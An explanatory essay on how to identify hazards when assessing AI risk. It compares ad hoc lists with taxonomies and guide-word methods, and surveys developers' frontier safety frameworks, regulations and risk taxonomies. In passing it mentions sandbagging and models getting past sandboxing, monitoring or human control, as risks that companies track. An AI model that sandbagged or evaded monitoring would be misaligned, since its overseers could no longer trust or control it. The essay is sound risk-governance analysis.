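# Systematic hazard identification for AI risk: taxonomies compared with ad hoc lists

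## What hazard identification is and how a taxonomy differs from an ad hoc list

Hazard identification is an early step in assessing the risks of a system. People who build, run or regulate the system look for ways it could cause harm and describe each one well enough for somebody else to study it, before anyone estimates how likely or severe the harm would be. Operators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors and offshore oil platforms have done this for decades, and companies that develop or use artificial intelligence now face the same task. They can write down the risks their experts happen to think of, which produces an ad hoc list. Or they can work through a scheme that fixes where they look next, such as a taxonomy (an ordered classification, usually in levels). Advocates of such schemes expect them to turn up more hazards, including serious ones the experts would have missed, and this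 can be tested against evidence.

### Five terms and an example

An imaginary regional electricity distributor runs the poles, cables and substations between the high-voltage grid and people's homes. It uses an AI agent (a language model that acts through other software) to schedule repairs, order parts and answer customers. The agent can read network data, such as which lines are live and where the faults are, send email and issue work orders to repair crews. It cannot connect or disconnect lines, which only the engineers in the control room can do.

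The basic vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or illness, or damage to property or the environment. Work on AI usually adds damage to society. An electric shock to a line worker and a week without power for a care home are both harms.

ISO/IEC defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Under this definition, the live line and the agent's dependence on network data that may be out of date are both hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows a narrower usage, in which a hazard has some inherent power to hurt, as high voltage or a pathogen does, while poor data quality or unclear authority is only a "risk source". The wider definition suits AI better because software has no comparable power to hurt by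 itself.

An event is an occurrence that can turn the hazard into harm. Here, the event is the agent issuing a work order that describes a line as dead just after the control room has re-energised it. A scenario is the whole sequence from hazard to harm. For example, the control room re-energises a line during a storm, but the update reaches the database forty minutes late. In the meantime, the agent reads the old status and sends a crew to replace an insulator. The crew, sixteen hours into a shift, skips the required voltage test, and a worker touches the live conductor.

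Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break likelihood down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. To quantify these, the distributor could estimate how often crews work from the agent's orders, how often an order gives the wrong line status, and how often the crew's own test catches the mistake.

"Risk" has another meaning, which causes some confusion. ISO's general standard, *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good. An unexpected chance to buy transformers cheaply would count as a risk. Ziosi and colleagues use ISO 31000's order of steps but take their priorities from the safety guide, which is the sensible choice when the subject is harm.

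The agent in the example cannot switch circuits, but it can still create an electrical danger through what it writes to the people who handle the lines. A hurried assessor who considers only the first fact might conclude that the agent poses no electrical danger.

### Why a later step cannot repair an omission

Ziosi and colleagues divide the risk process into five steps: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. ISO 31000 uses the same order with slightly different names and groups the middle three steps as "risk assessment". In planning, the distributor determines what the agent is for, whom it affects and how much risk the company will accept. In identification, it looks for hazards and scenarios, and in analysis it estimates the likelihood and severity of each. It then compares the results with the limits set in planning during evaluation, and reduces any risks that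 exceed them during mitigation.

Every step after hazard identification works from the list it produces. If nobody at the distributor thinks of outdated line status, nobody will estimate how often it occurs, give the agent an old database to see what work order it produces, or add a rule that each order must show the age of its data. A committee draft of ISO 31000 (ISO, 2007) calls comprehensive identification critical because a risk missed at this stage "is excluded from further analysis". NSW Government's *Chapter 5*, part of a risk toolkit for public bodies in the Australian state, has assessors examine the existing controls on a risk once they have identified it, so the controls on an unlisted risk go unexamined.

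ISO/IEC point out that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it can only mean protected from recognised ones. A system can therefore be called safe even if hazard identification missed some of its hazards.

A bad estimate is easier to correct than a hazard that nobody listed, because people can see the estimate and dispute it. If the analysts write down that crews catch 99 wrong orders in 100, for example, a line worker can read the figure and object.

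A missed hazard can still be found later or controlled by luck. Australia's offshore safety regulator, in NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2022), wants operators to repeat the search after modifications, after accidents and at set intervals, which can bring a missed hazard onto the list. This still depends on identification, and a search prompted by an accident comes too late to prevent that accident. A control can also happen to stop a hazard nobody foresaw, as a rule that a human dispatcher approves every work order might in the storm scenario. Such protection is fragile because, as NOPSEMA warns, people may manage a control badly if they do not recognise its importance. A distributor that has not linked its approval step to a listed hazard could well drop the step to save time.

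NOPSEMA also advises operators to keep hazard identification separate from the risk estimation that follows, except at very simple facilities. A team that does both at once will be tempted to drop hazards that look improbable, and a hazard often looks improbable only because the team assumes that the existing controls work. An assumption such as "the crew always tests the line first" belongs in the analysis, where someone can check it.

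### Lists, checklists, taxonomies and guide words

If the distributor's IT manager, a lawyer and a customer-service lead spent an afternoon listing hazards, they might come up with leaked customer data, wrong answers about bills, parts ordered in absurd quantities, and a fraudster who emails instructions to the agent. All four are real hazards, but the list contains only what came up in conversation, and a reader cannot tell whether anyone considered the repair crews. People recall what they have experienced or recently read about, and nobody remembers an accident that happens at a given site once a century. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes AI risk assessors in general, including those behind developers' published safety policies, for selecting commonly cited hazards without recording the assumptions behind their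 selection.

A checklist is a fixed list of items or questions that the assessor goes through one by one. Checklists let assessors draw on other people's experience and help them avoid forgetting things, but they only include items that somebody has already thought of. NOPSEMA would use them only as a final check after other studies, because they can miss hazards peculiar to one facility and do little to encourage lateral thinking. For example, a generic AI checklist covering privacy, bias and security would omit work on live conductors.

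A taxonomy used to search for hazards gives the assessor headings to fill. *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, published on the website of the PRA (probabilistic risk assessment) for AI project by Wisakanto's group, has five levels: broad categories, groups, single aspects of a system, clusters of hazards and individual hazards. The four broad categories are the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (roughly, how it can interact with its surroundings) and the domains in which harm occurs, such as individuals, society and the biosphere. An assessor who considers the distributor's agent under "Speed & Scale", one of the affordances, may notice that it could issue several hundred work orders in a minute and send every crew to the wrong end of the region during a storm, even if nobody knew of such a case beforehand. The distinction from a checklist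 is not sharp, however, because an assessor who ticks off the headings without thinking is using the taxonomy as one.

Guide words are short words such as "more", "late" or "other than". The assessor applies each one to every part of the system to suggest how that part could depart from its designers' intentions. The words contain no information about hazards, but applying "late" to "network data" leads almost directly to the worker on the live line. The best-known guide-word method is the chemical industry's hazard and operability study, or HAZOP.

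| Way of looking | What prompts the next idea | When the search ends | What it might yield for the distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc list | Memory, discussion, recent news | When ideas run out | Leaked customer data |
| Checklist | The next item on a fixed list | After the last item | A missing access control |
| Taxonomy | The next heading in a classification | When the assessor has examined every heading | Hundreds of wrong work orders in a minute |
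| Guide words | A word paired with a part of the system | When every pair has had its turn | An order based on late network data |

All of these need people who know the system. NOPSEMA describes hazard identification as usually a brainstorming exercise by a skilled and experienced group, and judges that a simple guide-word session will satisfactorily find most of the hazards at many facilities. Structure changes what prompts the group's thinking and when the group may stop. PRA for AI goes further and claims that its taxonomy allows more comprehensive discovery than "ad-hoc lists". That claim comes from the people who built the taxonomy, and testing it would require a comparison with a competent group working without one.

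### What makes a search systematic

A systematic search follows a rule for where to look, which the team sets before it starts. The rule might be to consider every heading of a taxonomy, every pairing of guide word and component, or every task the agent performs. Such a rule can still leave gaps. One common pitfall NOPSEMA lists is covering all the plant and equipment but neglecting the activities and the different states each part can be in. The distributor could go through every function of its agent in normal conditions and never consider a storm. Studies that divide a system into sections can similarly miss hazards where the sections meet, and NOPSEMA asks operators to cover those points specifically.

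The team also records the places where it looked and found nothing. This record most clearly separates a systematic search from an ad hoc list, where a missing hazard could mean either that someone looked and was satisfied or that nobody looked. For the distributor, one such entry might read: "Direct switching of circuits. No hazard found. The agent has no credentials for the control system. Look again if this changes." If a supplier offers an upgrade two years later that lets the agent operate remote switches, the team can see from the entry which conclusion no longer holds. NOPSEMA similarly notes that a team inheriting an old study can't assume an area has no hazards because the study lists none. The earlier team may have searched badly or screened hazards out on wrong assumptions, or the facility may have changed since.

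Finally, other people must be able to repeat the search. NOPSEMA asks for an audit trail and for written reasons wherever a team excludes an area or drops a hazard. Ziosi and colleagues want a risk register (an organisation's file of identified risks) to record the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used and the changes between versions. With these records, a second team can repeat the search and compare results, whereas a critic could otherwise only offer another list.

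A search can meet all these conditions and still miss hazards. According to Ziosi and colleagues, earlier work by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett recommends taxonomies to reduce blind spots but cautions that they may give a misleading sense of completeness. A taxonomy can look complete even when a hazard falls under none of its headings.

### Sorting and searching

A team can have a taxonomy without using it to search for hazards. Suppose the distributor's three colleagues file each of their four hazards under the right heading, with the leak under privacy, the fraudster under security, and so on. The list is more orderly and could be mistaken for a structured assessment in a slide deck, but it contains the same four hazards as before.

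Sorting hazards under headings exposes duplicates, gives different departments a shared vocabulary, and makes it possible to compare one company's list with another's. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a large public catalogue of AI risks, illustrates the need because it includes many overlapping entries, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. But sorting covers only hazards that somebody has already found, whereas searching starts from the headings, including empty ones, and the assessor has to work on each until they find a hazard or record why there is none. Jackson and colleagues make this distinction when they describe the aspect taxonomy as an index to the whole space of hazards, in contrast to sampling that space through scenarios chosen in advance.

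A team can use the same taxonomy to look for hazards or to sort the ones it has already found, so a taxonomy's presence in an assessment is weak evidence of which the team did. Empty headings are better evidence, because a team that left them blank without comment was probably sorting.

### Where structured methods came from

Histories of the subject usually start with failure mode analysis, which the US military set down as a procedure in the late 1940s. The analyst takes a machine part by part, asks how each part can fail, and traces how the failure would affect the rest. Probabilistic risk assessment, which quantifies such chains of failure, became prominent in the Apollo programme, according to Wisakanto and colleagues. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues call the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees,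 two techniques that are still standard. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of small failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from one initial fault and works forward through each safety system, considering whether it stops the fault. The aerospace and chemical industries refined methods of this kind, including HAZOP, and regulators eventually built them into their requirements.

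These methods were developed for systems that can be divided into parts. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of power infrastructure, such as the distributor's own network. An engineer can draw the generators, lines, transformers and breakers, see how they connect, and combine their known failure rates into a figure for the whole network. Engineers can't do the same for the agent that now schedules repairs on that network, because nobody can yet split a large neural network into parts with known functions and failure rates. Jackson and colleagues add that classical risk assessment presumes that analysts can name most failure modes in advance, which fits poorly with language models working in open-ended settings. Analysts therefore can't use a parts list to decide where to look inside the model. The aspect taxonomy directs them to the system's properties and surroundings instead.

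## How AI developers draw up their lists of risks

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly start by naming a few catastrophes they consider plausible, rather than working from a parts list or a taxonomy. They publish these in a frontier safety framework, a policy covering which severe risks the company tracks and what it will do about them. Twelve companies have published frameworks since developers promised to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Readers can learn from the frameworks which risks each company worries about, but much less about how it chose them or what else it considered.

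### What the lists contain

Anthropic last updated its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how it meets Californian and European law. The table describes the other companies' 2025 frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared all twelve companies for the research group SaferAI. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

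| Developer and version | Risks tracked | Stated basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | The catastrophic risks it prioritises most; Risk Reports are to give the criteria |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Five published criteria |
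| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyberattack; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | A "holistic" assessment that takes in legal requirements |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Cyberattack; CBRN; harmful manipulation; automated machine-learning research; models reasoning their way around human control | Little or no reason for what it leaves out |
| Meta, 2025 | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | Criteria similar to OpenAI's, with written threat scenarios |
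| Amazon, 2025 | CBRN; cyberattack; automated AI research | Little or no reason for what it leaves out |
| Cohere, 2025 | Leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication | Research on the omitted risks is too immature |

The lists overlap heavily. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies track two to four risk areas, usually chosen from cyberattack, CBRN, manipulation and loss of control.

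The differences are harder to explain. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattack, although they are only the minimum that its Risk Reports must cover. Cyberattack was the first area in which an OpenAI model reached the top danger level, "Critical", as the company announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026. Both companies now give nuclear weapons less priority. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that it added a CBRN threshold in March 2025, but its weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a second tier of "Research Categories", which it studies without yet tracking them. It says it does less here because fissile material is hard to get and much of the relevant information is classified.

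The companies also use different thresholds for severe harm, and OpenAI has two. Under its Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In its Frontier Governance Framework, severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would meet only the second definition.

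### Where the entries come from

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined how the developers say they identify hazards. He found that they describe workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method. Lists produced this way are ad hoc, even if the experts are excellent.

In its newer document, OpenAI refers to "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks, but it then describes a set of sources: its own research, academics, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), government agencies and legal requirements. It doesn't explain where the people it consults looked for risks.

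The five criteria in the Preparedness Framework are much more specific. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is:

- plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm
- measurable with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm
- severe
- "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it

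A reader can use these criteria to argue that OpenAI has put a risk in the wrong place. But the criteria are for choosing among candidate risks, which a team must identify first. OpenAI does not publish the longer list it chose from, if it had one.

Some developers describe more of a procedure. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and maps the causal pathways that could lead to each. For one such outcome, the fully automated compromise of a corporate network with all its security patches installed, Meta describes an attack from beginning to end and lists the capabilities a model would need. This analysis could well turn up hazards along the pathways, but it begins only after somebody has chosen the outcome, so Meta maps no pathways to a catastrophe that nobody has proposed.

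Nvidia's approach is closer to a systematic search for hazards. The company keeps a repository of potential hazards, which product teams consult to identify the risks of their own product. Teams can find hazards there that they would not have thought of, and different teams at least start from the same material. Like any checklist, though, the repository can miss hazards that nobody has added to it.

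Companies also take entries and criteria from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria, and that it considered other companies' updated frameworks when revising its own. Company frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI then wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the Californian and European rules. Its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which is wording from the Californian statute. Because the teams had read each other's work, their agreement on the same four risks is weaker evidence that the lists are sound than it would be if they had searched independently.

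OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how much a developer's list of risks can depend on whom it is written for. The company tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework in 2023 but dropped it in the 2025 revision. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented that revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. A year later, "harmful manipulation" was one of the four risks in the document OpenAI wrote for regulators. The company calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release will work better than testing beforehand. That is a reasonable view about how to control manipulation, but it is a poor reason to omit it from a list of hazards.

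In the 2023 version, OpenAI also planned to study its tracked categories in depth while a separate workstream looked for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophe not yet on the list. The later versions include no such workstream.

### What European and American rules require

The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable models). Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but the obligations apply whether or not they sign. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

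Signatories to the Code must assess four specified risks (cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and look for others. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how a developer might put these requirements in writing. The developer follows a structured process for each model, assessing the four risks and then identifying any others that might do widespread damage to people's health, safety or basic rights, or to society as a whole. The template has no legal force. METR based an earlier edition mainly on the third draft of the Code and warned that nobody had reviewed that edition for compliance.

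The Code also specifies the sources of risk that developers should consider. Ziosi and colleagues summarise these as a model's capabilities (such as skill at cyberattack), its propensities (such as a tendency to make things up), its affordances, and others such as its configuration and the context of its use. A team that asked how each source could contribute to each kind of harm would be carrying out a taxonomy-led search, though with very broad headings.

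Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone does this. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its public summary for the Code, lists only the four specified risks. OpenAI doesn't say there which other threats to public health or fundamental rights it examined and rejected. It may have recorded them in the fuller framework that signatories give the EU's AI Office.

California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally, and they face fines of up to $1 million each time they violate that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear. The law defines the catastrophic risks it covers but leaves the method of finding them to the developer, so a company could comply with a list that its experts drew up in a few hours. The fines may also encourage developers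 to write shorter frameworks, because a company that makes fewer commitments has fewer to violate.

### How outside assessors scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0% if the company does not mention a practice to 100% for an exemplary account of it, with 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 50% for a moderately detailed account. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on risk identification, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

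The median score for risk identification was 16%. OpenAI scored highest with 32%, followed by Anthropic (26%), Meta (23%), and Google DeepMind and xAI (22% each). Nvidia scored 14% despite its repository, and Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored lowest, with 7% each. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 47%.

The companies did best at covering risks that are already well known, where OpenAI scored 63% and Google DeepMind 43%. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they left out. Meta scored 41% and xAI 31% on risk modelling (working out how a hazard leads to harm), and all the others scored below 30%. All twelve scored between 0% and 10% on finding risks that nobody has yet listed. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) may reveal new risks, and Nvidia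 says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve describes a process for discovering new categories of risk.

The exact percentages deserve little confidence, because Stelling's group chose the weights, deliberately set a high standard, and based that standard on a risk management framework whose lead author belongs to the group. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework. The scores near zero are more informative, because even assessors with quite different standards would probably agree when a document leaves out a process.

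A company may have a process that its framework doesn't mention. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because Stelling and colleagues counted only what was in the frameworks. They also assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. The current policy requires each Risk Report to document the criteria Anthropic uses to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. That should make omissions easier to question, but it still doesn't commit the company to searching for new kinds of risk.

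### Capabilities, access and surroundings

Ziosi and colleagues found that many frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, and to some extent on what it tends to do, but give less systematic attention to its affordances and the context of its deployment. This can hide how the choice of settings, the means of access and the connections to other software affect the risk.

Suppose, for example, that the developer of the electricity distributor's agent has thoroughly tested whether the underlying model helps with pathogens and cyberattacks. The results would be the same whether the model answered questions in a chat window or sent repair crews to power lines. Only an assessor who looked at the work orders and the database behind them would have a reason to consider that a line's recorded status might be out of date.

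Developers have had the same problem inside their own companies. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described its response to a security incident that summer involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It also disclosed that its monitoring, which had focused on the uses it considered riskiest, had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools.

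OpenAI had identified this hazard in the cyberattack section of its Preparedness Framework, where it warned that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control of all other risks. But the warning appears under a capability threshold, and the risk in a research cluster also depends on what each run can access. A list with separate headings for access and surroundings would have prompted someone to check each run, whatever the model's capability level.

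Both companies have since moved in this direction. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI now depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much access it has to sensitive assets. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and the company says the new version will better reflect the environments models operate in.

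### The case for a short list

OpenAI makes the best argument for tracking only a few risks. It believes that a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and it sets strict criteria for tracking them so that the worst get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic similarly wants to keep its policy focused on its most central measures, and it deals with other harms through its usage rules and its research on social effects.

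A short list also lets a company attach a test and a response to every entry. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Such a model needs strong safeguards before release. At "Critical", where a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

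These commitments can be demanding to keep, which is some evidence that developers take them seriously. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. It then required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and it kept many research workloads paused until they met stricter security standards. No company could do this for several hundred hazards, and one that tried would probably just write a sentence of reassurance for each.

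This is a good argument for acting on a short list, but it doesn't show that the right risks are on it. Showing that would require comparing the list with the results of a wider search, and none of the frameworks describes such a comparison. The criteria can also exclude serious hazards for reasons unrelated to their seriousness. A catastrophe that nobody knows how to test for fails OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable, though OpenAI keeps some such risks as Research Categories, including sandbagging, in which a model performs differently under test than in real use. Cohere excludes autonomy and self-replication because the research on them is immature. Immature research is a good reason to be unsure how likely a harm is, but likelihood should be assessed during risk analysis, after the hazard is on the list.

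Slow harms can also be left off OpenAI's list, because it tracks only harms that are immediate or irreparable. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists five broad areas of risk, including the integrity of information and gradual effects on employment and education. It judges that information risks have already caused considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger an AI catastrophe remain poorly understood. A developer can reasonably reply that its framework is for catastrophes and that other policies cover the rest, but it should still be able to show that it considered whether any of these slower harms could become catastrophic.

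A company can search widely for risks without tracking every one it finds. Most of the expense comes from building tests and safeguards, and the company can reject a candidate risk long before that stage. OpenAI could apply its five criteria to a public catalogue such as the MIT AI Risk Repository and publish the candidates it rejected, each with the criterion it failed. The list of tracked risks might not change, but critics could then dispute specific rejections.

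## Choosing among existing taxonomies of AI risk

A company that wants to search widely for hazards can take its headings from an existing taxonomy. There are now dozens of AI risk taxonomies, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026). They divide the subject differently, and assessors tend to find hazards that match the heading they are looking at. For example, the electricity distributor's team will start with customer data if it opens a taxonomy at "privacy", but with the repair crews if it opens one at "physical harm".

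### What the headings divide

Some taxonomies divide risks by cause. The MIT AI Risk Repository's Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it is caused before or after deployment. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes IBM's Risk Atlas as classifying risks by where they originate: training data, inference (the model's processing of an input), output, agentic behaviour or non-technical sources.

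Other taxonomies classify risks by the harm done. The MIT repository's Domain Taxonomy is mostly organized by areas of harm, such as privacy and misinformation. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) exclude causes and list nine types of harm, from physical injury to environmental damage. They also mention a taxonomy by Sony researchers for speech-generating models, which separates the people affected from those responsible.

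AIR 2024 collects what governments and companies restrict or prohibit. TASRA, by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, sorts risks by who created the technology and what they expected of it. The aspect taxonomy in PRA for AI lists properties of the system and its surroundings.

| Headings divide by | Likely to come up at the distributor | Easily missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The control room updates a line's status late | Who gets hurt, and how badly |
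| Area of harm | A shock to a line worker | The second and third ways of causing the same shock |
| Affected people | Customers who depend on home ventilators | Damage with no obvious victim, such as oil leaking from a transformer |
| Policy violation | A customer's data reaching a stranger | A lawful work order based on old data |
| Responsible actor | A supplier that knows of a fault and sells the agent anyway | The technical steps that lead to an accident |
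| System property | Hundreds of work orders in a minute | The company's own habits, such as sixteen-hour shifts |

A patient assessor can identify any hazard from any of these starting points, but a tired one will probably miss those listed in the right-hand column.

### Taxonomies built from existing documents

Builders of bottom-up taxonomies collect documents, extract the risks and group them. The largest such effort is the MIT repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Risk Repository*. In April 2024 they searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for frameworks and taxonomies of AI risk. Together with citation searches and expert suggestions, the search produced 17,288 records. They used software to predict from their early decisions which records were likely to be relevant, so they could stop after screening 7,945. They read 91 documents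 in full and kept 43. Only 21 of those came from the database search, with 13 from following citations and 9 from experts.

Since then, experts and readers have suggested another 122 documents, and the 31 that qualified were added to the repository. The first version, in August 2024, held about 770 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). By spring 2025 the count was 1,612 from 65 documents, and it is now 1,725 from 74. The number of separate hazards is smaller because many entries repeat each other. Entries also vary in breadth, from "privacy risks" to a model leaking sensitive information.

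Slattery's team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. They filed entries under the headings of an existing taxonomy, revised the headings to account for entries that did not fit, and tried again. For causes, they began with Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI and settled on a final version after three rounds. For domains, they began with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which had six areas. The entries that did not fit mostly concerned unsafe or failing AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance, so the team revised the taxonomy to include them, ending with seven domains.

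The domains now contain 24 subdomains. The team added the latest, multi-agent risks, after the first release. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines it as covering conflict, collusion and cascading failures among interacting AI systems. The first version had no heading to prompt an assessor to consider that the distributor's agent and a supplier's sales agent might react to each other's messages and cause the distributor to order far too many fuses.

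A narrower review, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), covers only large-scale threats to societies or economies. Its researchers found 1,781 documents, removed duplicates, had three people independently screen the remaining 1,452, and kept 86. They read these rapidly and identified 13 categories of risk, including "Democracy", "Power" and "Irreversible change", and 50 sources of risk. They recorded what academics discuss without judging whether any of it is plausible.

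The 13 categories are too broad to help the distributor much, but the 50 sources are better prompts for finding hazards. "Automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, helps the distributor think of the crew that skips its voltage test. "Dependency on providers" helps it think of a storm during which the agent's supplier is offline.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* derives its taxonomy from eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. Every line was read by hand, without language models, because they might have fabricated content. The taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories.

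The researchers generated 132 of the 314 categories by pairing items from two lists. Pairing each kind of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data gave 72 categories, and pairing each discriminatory activity with each protected characteristic gave 60. Some pairs are useful prompts. For example, pairing health data with unauthorised disclosure would prompt the distributor to check its register of customers on ventilators. But neighbouring pairs often describe nearly the same hazard, so the total overstates the taxonomy's coverage.

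### What the sources leave out

A bottom-up taxonomy can contain only what its sources contain, and the rules for choosing those sources narrow it further. Slattery and colleagues excluded non-English documents and those about a single sector, category of risk or location. A hazard peculiar to electricity networks could therefore enter the repository only if a general taxonomy happened to include it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) criticises the repository for concentrating on model developers and often overlooking the needs of smaller companies that deploy AI, such as the distributor.

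AIR 2024 leaves out the frontier safety frameworks because they don't legally bind users. None of the company policies it collected covered harm to workers' rights or job quality. That category is in the taxonomy only because a 2023 US executive order mentioned it, so a version based on company policies alone would have had no heading for harm to the people who repair the lines. A taxonomy built from policies also inherits the policy writers' other aims. Some categories, such as "subverting state authority", come from Chinese rules that AIR 2024 itself treats as partly censorship.

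*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) points out that incident records contain only harms that somebody noticed, reported and made public. They therefore miss slow harms. If the agent plans every repair for five years, the dispatchers may forget how to plan a night of storm repairs by hand, and nobody will report this until the agent fails.

Builders can reduce these gaps by drawing on different sources. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harm from 5.7 million Reddit posts. They built a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from these posts, without starting from an expert list. It includes harms that expert taxonomies tend to overlook, such as distinct kinds of privacy violation. The researchers also saw growing complaints of grief after a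 company discontinues an AI companion.

This source has its own distortions. Rowe and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 30% of the posts the model had marked as describing AI harm did not describe any. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. People can post only about harms they have noticed or already fear, so even a perfect reading of Reddit would miss any hazard that nobody has thought of.

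### Critch and Russell's decision tree

A top-down taxonomy starts from a logical division, which should avoid the limits of any set of documents. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, set out to cover every way in which AI technology could harm a whole society. The assessor answers up to five questions:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility".
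2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact is "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is "willful indifference".
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is "criminal weaponization", and if so, "state weaponization".

The taxonomy by Critch and Russell uses five yes-or-no questions. Each question splits the remaining cases in two, so the five questions give six types that together cover every case. Critch and Russell took this principle from fault trees, where the branches at each point must cover every possibility.

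Diffusion of responsibility is the type that most clearly justifies the exercise. Yampolskiy assumed in his earlier taxonomy that a system's creators share an intention, so it had no place for harm from many systems that separate groups built. Critch and Russell give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from various companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. They also tell a fictional story about fully automated companies that trade more and more with each other and end up using the land, water and air that people need.

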